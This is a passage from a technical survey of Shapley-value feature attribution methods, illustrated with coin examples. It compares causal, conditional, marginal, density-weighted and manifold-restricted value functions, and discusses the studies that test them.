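An analyst can favour root causes by giving equal weight to the orderings in which every known cause precedes its effects, and no weight to the rest. Reversing the rule favours immediate causes. The attributions still add up to the right total, but two features that contribute equally to every set no longer have to get equal credit. Frye and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because when one feature completely determines another, an analyst may well want the cause to get all the credit.

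They keep conditional removal and change only the orderings. In their experiment with a neural network that predicts income from census data, age, sex, native country and race had to come before the other eight features. Sex accounted for a fairly small share of the network's accuracy under ordinary conditional removal, but with the restricted orderings its share was the largest of any feature, at roughly 3%. That share is larger than it sounds, because 76% of people are in the same income class, which leaves little accuracy to attribute to all the features together.

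The result shows how well sex predicts income before marital status, occupation and working hours are known. It measures the effect of sex only if observing a person's sex is equivalent to setting it, which requires that no hidden factor influences both sex and the later features. This assumption is fairly plausible for sex but much less so for native country. In the third row of the coin table, the third coin is such a hidden factor, and the asymmetric values credit coin 2 with an effect it doesn't have.

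Heskes and colleagues point out another weakness of asymmetric attributions. Suppose a program returns 1 when two independent coins differ and 0 when they match. If the coins differ, each gets an attribution of 1/4. Adding an arrow of strength zero from coin 1 to coin 2 changes nothing about the coins or the program, but coin 1 must now come first, so the asymmetric attributions become $(0, 1/2)$. Causal Shapley values with equal weights don't change.

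Equal weights have a cost of their own, according to Sun and colleagues. In their example the first feature is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is the first plus another such number, and the program returns the larger of the two features. For the input $(1, 2)$, the second feature owes half its value to the first. Measured from the average output, which is 1, causal Shapley values give the features 1/4 and 3/4, so the second gets credit for some of what it inherited. (The figures that Sun and colleagues print differ, because they start from an output of 0 while still averaging over the second random number.)

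Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to the arrows of the graph and then adds up the credit of the arrows leaving each feature. An arrow into a feature has to come before the arrows out of it. In the example, each feature gets 1/2. DAG-SHAP also lets a cause act on the output after its effect has done so, which asymmetric values rule out. But it is still unstable, because adding the zero-strength arrow between the two independent coins changes its attributions from $(1/4, 1/4)$ to $(1/6, 1/3)$.

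### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, want to explain the real outcome $Y$ rather than a program's output. Their main example is a blood test. A patient should have fasted but ate breakfast, and the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams and $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, which 15% do. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes here, and without the reading it says nothing about who has it.

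Once the reading is known, breakfast size is strong evidence about diabetes. Under the assumed formula and noise level, a patient with a reading of 130 has a 99% chance of diabetes after eating 20 grams of carbohydrate but less than a 0.1% chance after 100 grams, because a large breakfast already accounts for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values, computed by conditioning on the observed features, therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes. Statisticians call this *collider bias*, where two independent causes become associated when you condition on their common effect.

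Martin and Haufe remove it by setting the other features instead of observing them. The contribution of feature $j$ in the context of $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

and they average over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. If somebody sets the glucose level by hand, it no longer reveals anything about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. Glucose keeps its credit, because feature $j$ itself is still only observed. It has to be. Setting a patient's glucose wouldn't give anyone diabetes, and do-Shapley, which sets everything, gives both features zero. A cc-Shapley value is therefore a mixture, and a high one doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the outcome. The values also need not add up to the prediction minus the average.

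In 3,000 randomly generated linear models with eight features, Martin and Haufe compared one feature's coefficient on its own with its coefficient when a second feature was observed or set. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient substantially, while setting it did not. In a more elaborate diabetes simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective although it raised the risk, but cc-Shapley values gave the correct direction.

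They also used measurements of eight proteins. Ordinary Shapley values gave one of them, PKC, a mixed or negative relevance for the level of another, PKA, while cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relevance that PKC has on its own. They computed both sets of values on data simulated from a causal model they had fitted to a published graph, so the test shows what the method does if that graph is right, but not whether the graph is right.

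Martin and Haufe report that causal Shapley values also give a large breakfast negative credit, and they call this false. It is false about diabetes, but a good program for reading this blood test must lower its estimate when the patient has eaten more, and an explanation of the program should include this. An engineer who deleted the breakfast column because cc-Shapley gives it zero credit would make the program worse.

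### Irrelevant in which sense

Many of these disagreements are about when a feature should get a score of zero. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts methods by what a feature must lack to count as irrelevant, and distinguishes five senses of irrelevance. The example of the matching coins shows the difference between most of them. Suppose the program returns coin 1, and coin 1 also determines the real outcome.

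| Sense of "irrelevant" | Coin 1 | Coin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: changing the entry never changes the program's output | no | yes |
| Marginal: the feature alone carries no information about the outcome | no | no |
| Conditional: it adds no information once the other features are known | yes | yes |
| Risk-based: the best achievable predictions are no worse without it | yes | yes |
| Causal: setting it in the world doesn't affect the outcome | no | yes, unless coin 2 influences coin 1 |

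("Marginal" and "conditional" describe information about the outcome here, not removal rules.)

Under two of the five senses, both coins are irrelevant, even the coin that determines the outcome. The same happens in a causal chain. If season affects rentals only through temperature, it adds nothing to a forecast that already includes temperature, but it is still a cause of rentals.

A zero attribution is weaker evidence than any of these. Raskutti and colleagues show that a feature gets a causal Shapley value of zero if setting it makes no difference, whichever other features are already set. Testing each feature alone isn't enough, because in the program that checks whether two independent coins differ, setting one coin alone never changes the expected output, but each coin still gets 1/4. A feature can also get zero when setting it does make a difference, because its effects can cancel.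 Suppose a third coin determines both coins, and a program returns 0 for $(0,0)$, 1 for $(1,0)$, 2 for $(0,1)$ and 1 for $(1,1)$. At $(1,1)$, coin 1 gets zero, although changing its entry always changes the output. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence on how often such cancellation happens in practice.

### How much of the graph anyone needs

Frye and colleagues' method for causal attributions can use whatever part of the causal order the analyst knows, even if that is only a single feature known to come first. This matters because the full causal graph is hardly ever known. Frye and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features.

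Heskes and colleagues ask for a little more. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order and decides for each group whether its members share a hidden cause or influence one another. In the rental data, they assumed a hidden cause for the two season variables and mutual influence among the weather variables. This is much easier than drawing every arrow, but the choice between a hidden cause and mutual influence can matter as much as the order. With both coins in one group, that choice alone determines whether the result is $(1/2, 0)$ or $(1/4, 1/4)$, and more tosses cannot show which choice is right. The method also needs the conditional distributions that make conditional removal hard, which they estimated by assuming that the features follow a normal distribution.

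Someone who only wants to know how the program responds to its inputs doesn't need any of this, and Janzing and colleagues are right to leave the graph out. But the answer can mislead a reader who takes it as advice about the world. If a model predicts drownings from ice-cream sales, changing the sales figure will change its prediction, but banning ice cream won't prevent drownings.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when such a reading would be safe. They change one yes-or-no input, hold the others fixed and average the change in the output over the dataset. Their theorem says that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that the model has learned the outcome's probabilities perfectly, that no relevant variable is missing and that no feature is an effect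 of the outcome. Only the last condition requires causal knowledge of the listed features, and it is far easier to check than a whole graph. (A direct cause that helps some people and harms others equally could still average out to zero, so the nonzero half of the theorem is the safer one.)

The ice-cream model fails because the weather is missing, and the blood test fails because glucose is an effect of diabetes. The matching coins have neither problem if coin 1 determines the outcome. But the theorem also assumes that one can learn from the data how the outcome depends on each feature separately, which is impossible when the coins always match.

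## The case for letting the purpose decide

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional removal should depend on what someone wants to learn, and that neither rule is right in general. Supporters of each rule have mostly argued that theirs is. Two of the paper's four authors, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, had introduced SHAP.

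An applicant rejected by a bank's program wants to know how that program works. Chen and colleagues would give her an explanation that is "true to the model", which means using marginal removal. A biologist who trains a model to find which genes affect patients' response to a drug is not interested in the model itself, since many others would fit the data equally well. Chen and colleagues recommend that he use conditional removal, which they call "true to the data". They think most uses of explanations resemble the applicant's.

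Statisticians had a similar argument about linear regression long before SHAP. According to the review *Shapley Explanations*, in 1980 Lindeman and colleagues proposed measuring a feature's importance by the variance it explains, averaged over every order of adding the features. Critics objected that a feature the regression doesn't use could get credit, and in 2005 Feldman proposed weighting the orders so that such a feature gets none. Grömping replied in 2007 that how much this objection matters depends on what the importances are used for.

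### Credit in a linear model

Chen and colleagues work with linear models, $f(x) = b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i$. In these models, marginal removal is equivalent to setting each removed feature to its mean $m_i$, and gives feature $i$ the attribution $b_i(x_i - m_i)$, as in the tests by Janzing and colleagues.

Conditional removal instead sets each removed feature to its expected value given the kept ones. Chen and colleagues' example is $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$. The features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that feature 1 is independent of the others and that features 2 and 3 have a correlation of $r$. The marginal attributions are $(1, 2, 3)$ for any $r$. Under conditional removal feature 1 still gets 1, but knowing that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected value of feature 3 from 0 to $r$, and the reverse holds too. Features 2 and 3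 then add the following amounts to $v(S)$:

| Kept, of features 2 and 3 | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| feature 2 only | 2 | $2 + 3r$ |
| feature 3 only | 3 | $3 + 2r$ |
| both | 5 | 5 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(2 + 3r) + (5 - 3 - 2r)\big] = 2 + \tfrac{r}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = \tfrac12\big[(3 + 2r) + (5 - 2 - 3r)\big] = 3 - \tfrac{r}{2}$$

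The gap between the two attributions is $1 - r$ instead of 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the three features get 1, 2.45 and 2.55. If every pair of features has that correlation, they get about 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, and a reader could hardly guess that the coefficients are 1, 2 and 3.

When the features are normally distributed, the slow part of the conditional calculation doesn't depend on the input being explained. Chen and colleagues compute it once and can then explain any number of inputs with a few matrix multiplications. The slow part still requires a calculation for every set of features, so for a model with many features they sample orderings of the features, and the estimates converge more slowly when correlations are high. SHAP's explainer for linear models can account for correlations in this way or ignore them. The SHAP documentation describes ignoring them as staying "true to the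 model".

### Credit for a feature the model never sees

Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to health survey data on 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index no credit, while conditional removal gave it some because it is correlated with features the model uses. With conditional removal, including body mass index among the features to be explained also made the other four relatively less important.

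Chen and colleagues say this is useful for detecting stand-ins for a sensitive feature that a developer has left out of a model. They add that an auditor could find them in other ways, such as checking correlations.

One of those other ways works with marginal removal too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a classifier that predicts a person's group using only the explanation of the model's decision. If it beats chance, the model treats the groups differently. Suppose the second glued coin stands for sex and the program uses only the first. The first coin's marginal attribution is 1/2 when the coins show 1 and −1/2 when they show 0, so the inspector would predict sex correctly every time. So even for an auditor looking for stand-ins, the purpose alone doesn't determine the rule.

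### Lowering the predicted risk of default

To test their advice for loan applicants, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

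The marginal ranking was certain to do at least as well as any other on this test. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting feature $i$ to its mean lowers them by exactly $b_i(x_i - m_i)$, which is the marginal attribution. After $k$ replacements, the log odds have fallen by the sum of $k$ marginal attributions, so the ranking that starts with the $k$ largest lowers them at least as much as any other. Chen and colleagues give nearly the same reason for their result. The test shows what marginal attributions measure in a linear model, but it doesn't show that they help applicants.

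An applicant who asks about her income may be thinking of a real raise, not just a different entry on the form. *Shapley Explanations* gives the example of someone who always saves a fixed share of her pay. Earning more would also raise the savings balance on her next application, and marginal removal leaves out that increase.

An attribution doesn't tell people how to improve their scores, even if they change only what's on the form. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0, and someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, so her single feature gets an attribution of 2. Her score is already as high as it can be, though the attribution might lead her to think that a higher $x$ would help.

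### Forty genes among a thousand

For the biologist's question, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso to the data and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions, once using conditional removal and once using marginal removal. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking.

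This is better evidence than the loan test, because the right answer doesn't come from the definition of either rule. But the answer concerns how the drug responses arose, not what the Lasso does. When several genes are closely correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. If it keeps a bystander and drops the real cause, marginal removal leaves the cause at the bottom of the list with the other unused genes, while conditional removal lifts it towards the bystander. But conditional removal also lifts bystanders when the Lasso has kept the real cause. The conditional ranking therefore makes a good shortlist for laboratory tests, which can separate causes from bystanders, but it would mislead anyone asking which genes the Lasso uses.

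Chen and colleagues also replaced the Lasso with an *Elastic Net*, a linear regression that tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features, and ranked the genes by marginal attributions. This worked about as well as the Lasso with conditional removal. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

The example of the glued coins shows why this works. An Elastic Net penalizes squared coefficients, and for a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the two coefficients are equal. Apart from a little shrinkage, the fitted model therefore returns the average of the coins, and marginal removal gives each coin 1/4. Conditional removal also gives each coin 1/4, for every model that predicts correctly when the coins are glued.

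The biologist can take this shortcut because he is free to choose his model, unlike someone who has to explain a Lasso that a hospital already uses. Chen and colleagues tested both approaches only on linear models and leave open which would work for other kinds.

### Realistic inputs and the subject of an explanation

Conditional removal runs the model only on realistic inputs and gives features credit for the information they carry. The Elastic Net result shows that the second doesn't require the first. The biologist wants features credited for their information, and he got that from marginal removal, even though it runs the Elastic Net on combinations of gene activity that no patient has.

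Whitehouse and colleagues make a similar separation in their definitions. They apply marginal removal either to a fitted model or to the *population regression* $\mu_0(x)$, which is the average real outcome among people with features $x$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_0(x_S,\, X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

The formula contains no fitted model, so it describes the world, even though it fills in the removed features without regard to the kept ones. But it requires $\mu_0$ to be defined at the spliced inputs. The glued coins never land as $(1,0)$, so that combination has no average outcome. If a combination is only rare, the average exists, but an analyst has few cases from which to estimate it.

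| Subject of the explanation | Any input allowed | Realistic inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal, but unused features can get credit |
| The process behind the data | Marginal removal applied to the population regression, where it exists | Conditional removal applied to an accurate model |

Neither of Chen and colleagues' two options fully suits an engineer in the top right cell, who wants to explain one particular program without running it on impossible inputs. For future work, they suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. The two rules would then agree, and changing one factor at a time would produce no unrealistic inputs.

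### A catch-22

Chen and colleagues were partly answering Kumar and colleagues, who had called the choice between the rules a catch-22. Kumar and colleagues argue that conditional removal requires a lot of extra modelling and gives answers that change when somebody lists a redundant feature. Marginal removal avoids both problems, but it depends on how the model behaves where it has learned little, which they consider irrelevant to the prediction. Chen and colleagues reply that each rule is meaningful in the right context.

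That reply settles which quantity to compute, but not how hard it is to get a good answer. The rejected applicant's explanation may still rest on the program's output for an applicant who could not exist. The biologist still needs the joint distribution of 1,000 genes, unless he switches to another model. So Kumar and colleagues can be right about the drawbacks of each rule while Chen and colleagues are right that the rules serve different purposes.

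Some of Kumar and colleagues' other objections apply whatever the purpose. For example, in the model $x_1 x_2$, where the features are independent with mean 0, the two removal rules agree, and $v(S)$ is zero unless both features are kept. Each feature therefore gets half of the output, whatever its value. At $(10,\, 0.1)$ the output is 1, and both features get 1/2, although one value is a hundred times the other.

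Another objection is that Shapley values explain why an output differs from the average output, which may not occur in any actual case. For the first of the glued coins, the attributions explain why the program returned 1 instead of 1/2, but the program never returns 1/2 for a real toss.

Kumar and colleagues also cite a study of data scientists in which many misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. This complicates Chen and colleagues' proposal, because choosing a rule by its purpose requires knowing which question each rule answers. Kumar and colleagues recommend starting from a specific question, such as whether a model relies on a spurious correlation, and developing a method for it. They doubt that Shapley values answer many such questions directly.

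### Saying which quantity it is

More recent work often treats the two rules as measuring different things. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* describes them as having different *estimands* (the quantities that estimates are supposed to approximate), with neither preferable in every case.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* applies the same reasoning to the rows that supply the replacement values. To save time, analysts often compress the training data into a few representative rows, which changes the quantity being estimated. Take the program $x_1 x_2$ and the glued coins at $(1,1)$. With real tosses as replacements, each coin's marginal attribution is 1/4. If an analyst compresses the data to one average row, $(1/2, 1/2)$, each coin gets 3/8, and more computation will not bring that back to 1/4.

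Sarpong and Commey conclude that a Shapley value reported without its value function is "an underdetermined quantity". They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It requires authors to describe the model and the output they explain, what counts as a feature, where replacement values come from, the value function, the sampling scheme, the mathematical properties that hold, and the approximation error. Authors must also check that the explanation changes when they randomize the model's weights, report a measure of quality, and list the known problems that apply.

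Their worked example is a credit model with 14 features. Its report specifies marginal removal with 1,000 reference rows and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. For tabular data, they recommend marginal removal as the default for tree models, and discussing conditional values when features are correlated for structural reasons, such as one column being computed from another. They also advise checking that two methods share an output, a set of features and a value function before reporting that the methods disagree.

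The checklist would prevent many confusions and take authors little effort. But none of its ten items requires authors to say what decision the explanation should inform, so a study could comply with all of them and still give the biologist an explanation that suits the loan applicant.

### Eight variants tested on analysts

If different purposes need different rules, people should do a given job better with the rule that suits it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* gives some evidence about this from its study of 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud, and the explained models were logistic regressions and boosted trees.

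For each case, a participant saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and a few automatically written sentences about them. The participant then said whether the case was risky, how confident they were, and whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied which of eight kinds of Shapley value the explanation used, and some cases had no explanation. The results are odds ratios. For clarity, they compare each kind with the average explanation, and for the other two questions they compare it with no explanation.

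| How removed features are filled in | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Means | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform draws from each feature's range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal (each feature drawn separately) | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual (a changed input with a different prediction) | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
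| Rows whose outputs lie in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants found the joint-marginal explanations clearest, though these rely on even less realistic inputs than marginal removal does. The researchers suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier to follow, but marginal removal is just as true to the model and its score was unremarkable. The two methods even give identical attributions whenever a model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

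Whether a payment is fraudulent is a question about the world, so Chen and colleagues' argument would favour conditional removal for this job. Explanations that used it raised participants' confidence more than any other kind did, but left their accuracy the same as with no explanation. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The study's researchers warn that such explanations may lead people to trust a model too much.

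This was not a very strong test of conditional removal. The margin of error for accuracy is wide enough to allow a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers also trained networks to predict the attributions. The network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 63% of the time for conditional removal and 80% for marginal removal. Participants also judged cases, not models, so the study can't show which rule would help an auditor find a fault in a program.

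### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem that closely resembles Chen and colleagues' choice. It concerns rankings of features by importance over a whole dataset. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, *stable* if retraining the model doesn't change it, and *complete* if it has no ties. The theorem shows that no ranking can have all three properties if different training runs can reverse the order of two features.

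The coin example is enough to prove this. Suppose that one training run produces a program that returns the first coin and another produces a program that returns the second. A complete ranking has to put one coin on top, say the first. If the ranking is stable, it puts the first coin on top for both programs, so it is not faithful to the program that returns the second.

Caraker and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is about one model, from stability, which is about all the models that training on the same data might produce. This distinction largely matches the one between being true to the model and being true to the data.

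They also measured how often rankings change in practice by repeatedly training boosted trees on 77 public datasets. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the datasets, with 10% as the threshold for how often two features must swap places. Across three different training settings on eight of the datasets, the share with unstable rankings ranged from 50% to 75%.

Their remedy is to train 25 or more models, average the attributions and report ties between features that the average can't separate. If half of the models use only the first coin and half use only the second, their attributions of $(1/2, 0)$ and $(0, 1/2)$ average to $(1/4, 1/4)$. This matches the conditional answer without requiring the analyst to estimate a conditional distribution. But it may not describe any of the models, since each uses only one coin.

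Caraker and colleagues extend the theorem to conditional attributions, provided the two features have equal effects on the outcome and play the same causal role. The linear example suggests that the problem is less serious for these attributions. Suppose retraining swaps the coefficients of features 2 and 3, from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2. The ranking at $(1,1,1)$ flips under both rules, but the gap between the attributions is 1 under marginal removal and only $1 - r$ under conditional removal. With a correlation of 0.9, the conditional attributions are 2.45 and 2.55, which a sensible reader would treat as a tie. With glued coins, the conditional attributions of an accurate model are always equal, so there is no ranking to flip.

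Caraker and colleagues' experiments don't settle how conditional removal performs. They compared two modes of TreeSHAP, but the "interventional" mode they used for conditional removal is marginal removal in the sense used here. They caution that this is not a definitive test. Rankings become stable once the features' true effects differ enough, but the difference required varied between their simulations. At a correlation of 0.9, rankings stopped flipping in one simulation when the coefficients differed by 0.2. In another, the flip rate was still 40% at a difference of 0.5.

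The theorem also doesn't limit explanations of a single, fixed model. Caraker and colleagues say that an audit for stand-ins based on one model can amount to a coin flip when the features are collinear. That warning is fair if a regulator wants to draw conclusions about a lender's whole training procedure or next month's model. But a regulator who audits the program that rejected an applicant can still get a faithful and complete ranking of its features.

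## Value functions that intervene but stay near the data

A regulator who wants a faithful ranking for one program still has to decide which inputs to run it on. Marginal removal uses impossible inputs, and conditional removal can credit features the program ignores. Several researchers have looked for a value function that avoids both problems.

No such function exists for the glued coins. An explanation that uses only the possible inputs must be the same for the program that returns the first coin and the program that returns the second. If it always gave the unused coin zero, both coins would get zero, and nothing would account for the difference of 1/2 between the output and its average. At least when features are tied this tightly, an explanation can't use only possible inputs, always give unused features zero, and also account for the whole difference.

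### Weighting outputs by density

Yeh and colleagues propose *Joint Baseline Shapley*, which is baseline removal with one change. It multiplies each output by $p$, the probability density of the input that produced it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}})$$

An impossible input has zero density, so the model's output there can't affect the attributions. With the input $(1,1)$ and the reference $(0,0)$, the program $f = x_1$ has $v = 1/2$ when both coins keep their input values and $v = 0$ otherwise, so each coin gets 1/4. The model $k$, which returns 10 on $(1,0)$, gets the same explanation.

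The formula comes from a set of axioms that refer to both the model and the data. The value function must be linear in $f$ and linear in $p$. Keeping a feature must make no difference if neither $f$ nor $p$ depends on it. $v(S)$ may depend only on inputs that share the kept values, and when no features are kept, it may depend only on the output and the density at the reference. These axioms imply that $v(S)$ depends on two numbers, the output and the density at one spliced input. Since it must be linear in each, it is a multiple of their product. A last axiom, that the attributions add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$, sets the factor to 1.

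The second coin gets credit because this version of the dummy property is weaker than the usual one. It guarantees zero credit only to a feature that affects neither the model nor the density, and the second coin affects the density.

In return, the method is robust to changes where data are rare. Suppose two models satisfy

$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\; p(x) \le \varepsilon$$

for every input, so that they can differ a lot only where the density is low. Their value functions then differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every $S$. Yeh and colleagues show that neither baseline nor conditional removal has such a guarantee, even with a larger multiple of $\varepsilon$. In their counterexample for conditional removal, the model is $x_1$, the features are independent, and the explained input has a very rare value of $x_2$. Somebody changes the model to add a large number $C$ to the output whenever $x_2$ has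 exactly that value. The change affects hardly anyone, but $v(\{2\})$ rises by $C$. That seems right to me only as a warning about rare regions in general, because the person being explained is one of the few affected, and most of that person's output is now $C$.

 The guarantee therefore also lets an explanation play down the main reason for an unusual person's prediction.

Yeh and colleagues tested the guarantee on census data. They trained a network to predict high incomes from data in which they had tied income more closely to sex. They then fine-tuned it to respond to sex in the opposite direction on inputs away from the data. The original and fine-tuned networks agreed on over 99% of test cases. After the fine-tuning, the importance of sex turned negative under baseline and marginal removal but fell only slightly under the joint baseline. The result for conditional removal was in between,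 although Frye and colleagues had seen little change in a similar test.

The joint baseline requires estimating the density, which is easier than estimating conditional distributions. One trains a classifier to tell real inputs from inputs with some features set to the reference, and the odds it assigns to an input being real are proportional to the density. On photographs from 50 classes, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate network.

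### Explaining the product

Yeh and colleagues compared deletion scores on the same photographs, measured as the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The joint baseline did best when they tracked the output times the density, scoring 0.207 against 0.27 for ordinary baseline removal. When they tracked the output alone, ordinary baseline removal did best, scoring 0.504 against 0.549.

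Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the joint baseline explains this product instead of the model. In their example, two features are independent and standard normal, and the model is $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. Then

$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

The first feature cancels out. The only feature the model uses gets zero, and the feature it ignores gets all the credit. (The example doesn't work as a comparison with marginal removal, because the model's average output is infinite and the marginal attributions don't exist. The objection to the joint baseline still holds.)

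The problem doesn't depend on such an exact cancellation. Suppose a program returns 1 whatever the coins show. The coins are independent, and the first shows 1 on 90% of tosses while the second is fair. At $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the reference, the joint baseline gives the first coin an attribution of 0.4. The output doesn't depend on that coin, so the 0.4 reflects only that the coin shows 1 more often than 0.

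### Discarding inputs outside a region

Taufiq and colleagues propose *ManifoldShap*, which uses the density only to decide which inputs count. Two of them, Patrick Blöbaum and Lenon Minorics, had written the causal defence of marginal removal with Janzing. They still hold that removal should set the kept features instead of observing them, but they now argue that a model's behaviour on the data manifold is what mainly characterizes it. Someone therefore chooses a region $Z$ of acceptable inputs, and the value function is

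$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\big]$$

If the do-operator applies to the program's inputs, as it did for Janzing and colleagues, this amounts to marginal removal with the unacceptable draws thrown away. With a classifier $g$ that returns 1 inside $Z$ and 0 outside, an analyst can estimate it as a ratio:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\; g(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[g(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big]}$$

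The denominator is the share of draws that land inside $Z$. Dividing by it makes the result an average of the model's outputs, unlike the joint baseline's product.

If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ elsewhere. Taufiq and colleagues prove that no rule with this kind of guarantee can draw its inputs from a distribution closer to the one marginal removal uses.

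They tested the method on two correlated features, with a model that returned the value of the first. Marginal removal always ranked the first feature higher. ManifoldShap ranked the second higher for 4% of 500 inputs, and conditional removal did so for over 30%. They then made the model also respond to the second feature, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. Marginal removal now ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

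Their test on real data simulates a developer who wants to hide discrimination. The classifier, applied to data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, uses only race inside $Z$ and only two made-up columns correlated with race outside it. Under marginal removal, conditional removal and a version of the joint baseline, a made-up column ranked first for more defendants than race did. Under ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most defendants and a made-up column never did. The test favours ManifoldShap, though, because the classifier and the explanation use the same $Z$. A real auditor would have to guess the boundary the developer had chosen.

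ManifoldShap can work with a poor estimate of the density, since it uses the estimate only to check whether an input is above or below a threshold. With 50 correlated features, it ranked the right feature first for about 80% of inputs using a badly fitted density and for 81% using the true density.

### The choice of region

In the glued-coins example, the attributions depend on $Z$. Suppose $Z$ contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the program returns the first coin. When the calculation keeps the second coin at 1 and redraws the first, it discards every 0 because $(0,1)$ is outside $Z$. So $v(\{2\})$ is 1, and the attributions are $(1/4, 1/4)$, the same as under conditional removal. If $Z$ contains all four inputs, the calculation discards nothing, and the attributions are $(1/2, 0)$, the same as under marginal removal. Choosing between these two versions of $Z$ therefore means choosing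 between conditional and marginal removal, a choice ManifoldShap was supposed to avoid.

The data alone don't determine the right region. Suppose the glue is weak and the coins disagree on 1% of tosses. If $Z$ is the smallest region that holds at least 99.9% of the data, it contains all four inputs, and the second coin gets zero. If $Z$ only has to hold 95%, it contains two inputs, and the second coin gets 1/4, even though the program and the coins are the same.

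Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove the dummy property only for a $Z$ in which the acceptable values of each feature don't depend on the other features. The set of all four coin inputs meets this condition, but the set of the two that can occur doesn't, and neither does the narrow diagonal band that two highly correlated measurements usually form. In their simulation with a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional removal, and they call this behavior a potential failure mode.

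They also defend giving credit to an unused feature in these cases, because another model could use that feature and still match the first everywhere in $Z$. Supporters of conditional removal make the same argument. The position is reasonable, but it weakens the complaint by Taufiq and colleagues that conditional removal credits features the model doesn't use.

### Rules from a database

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) replaces the density threshold with explicit rules. Many training tables come from databases in which some columns determine others. In the paper's loan example, an applicant's age determines a column called life stage. If marginal removal keeps an age of 35 and takes everything else from a 63-year-old, it produces a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". RelShap changes the life stage to "middle" and, by default, keeps the other replacements. It can also enforce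 rules such as which currencies go with which region.

For one rejected applicant, life stage had the largest attribution under marginal removal, 0.23. Under RelShap it got zero, and age came first.

Lee and colleagues tested this with a program that returns 1 for anyone over 50 and adds a further amount, which depends on life stage, only when age and life stage contradict each other. Age should therefore come first for every real applicant. The methods differed in how often they broke the rule:

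| Method | Feature sets that led to a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
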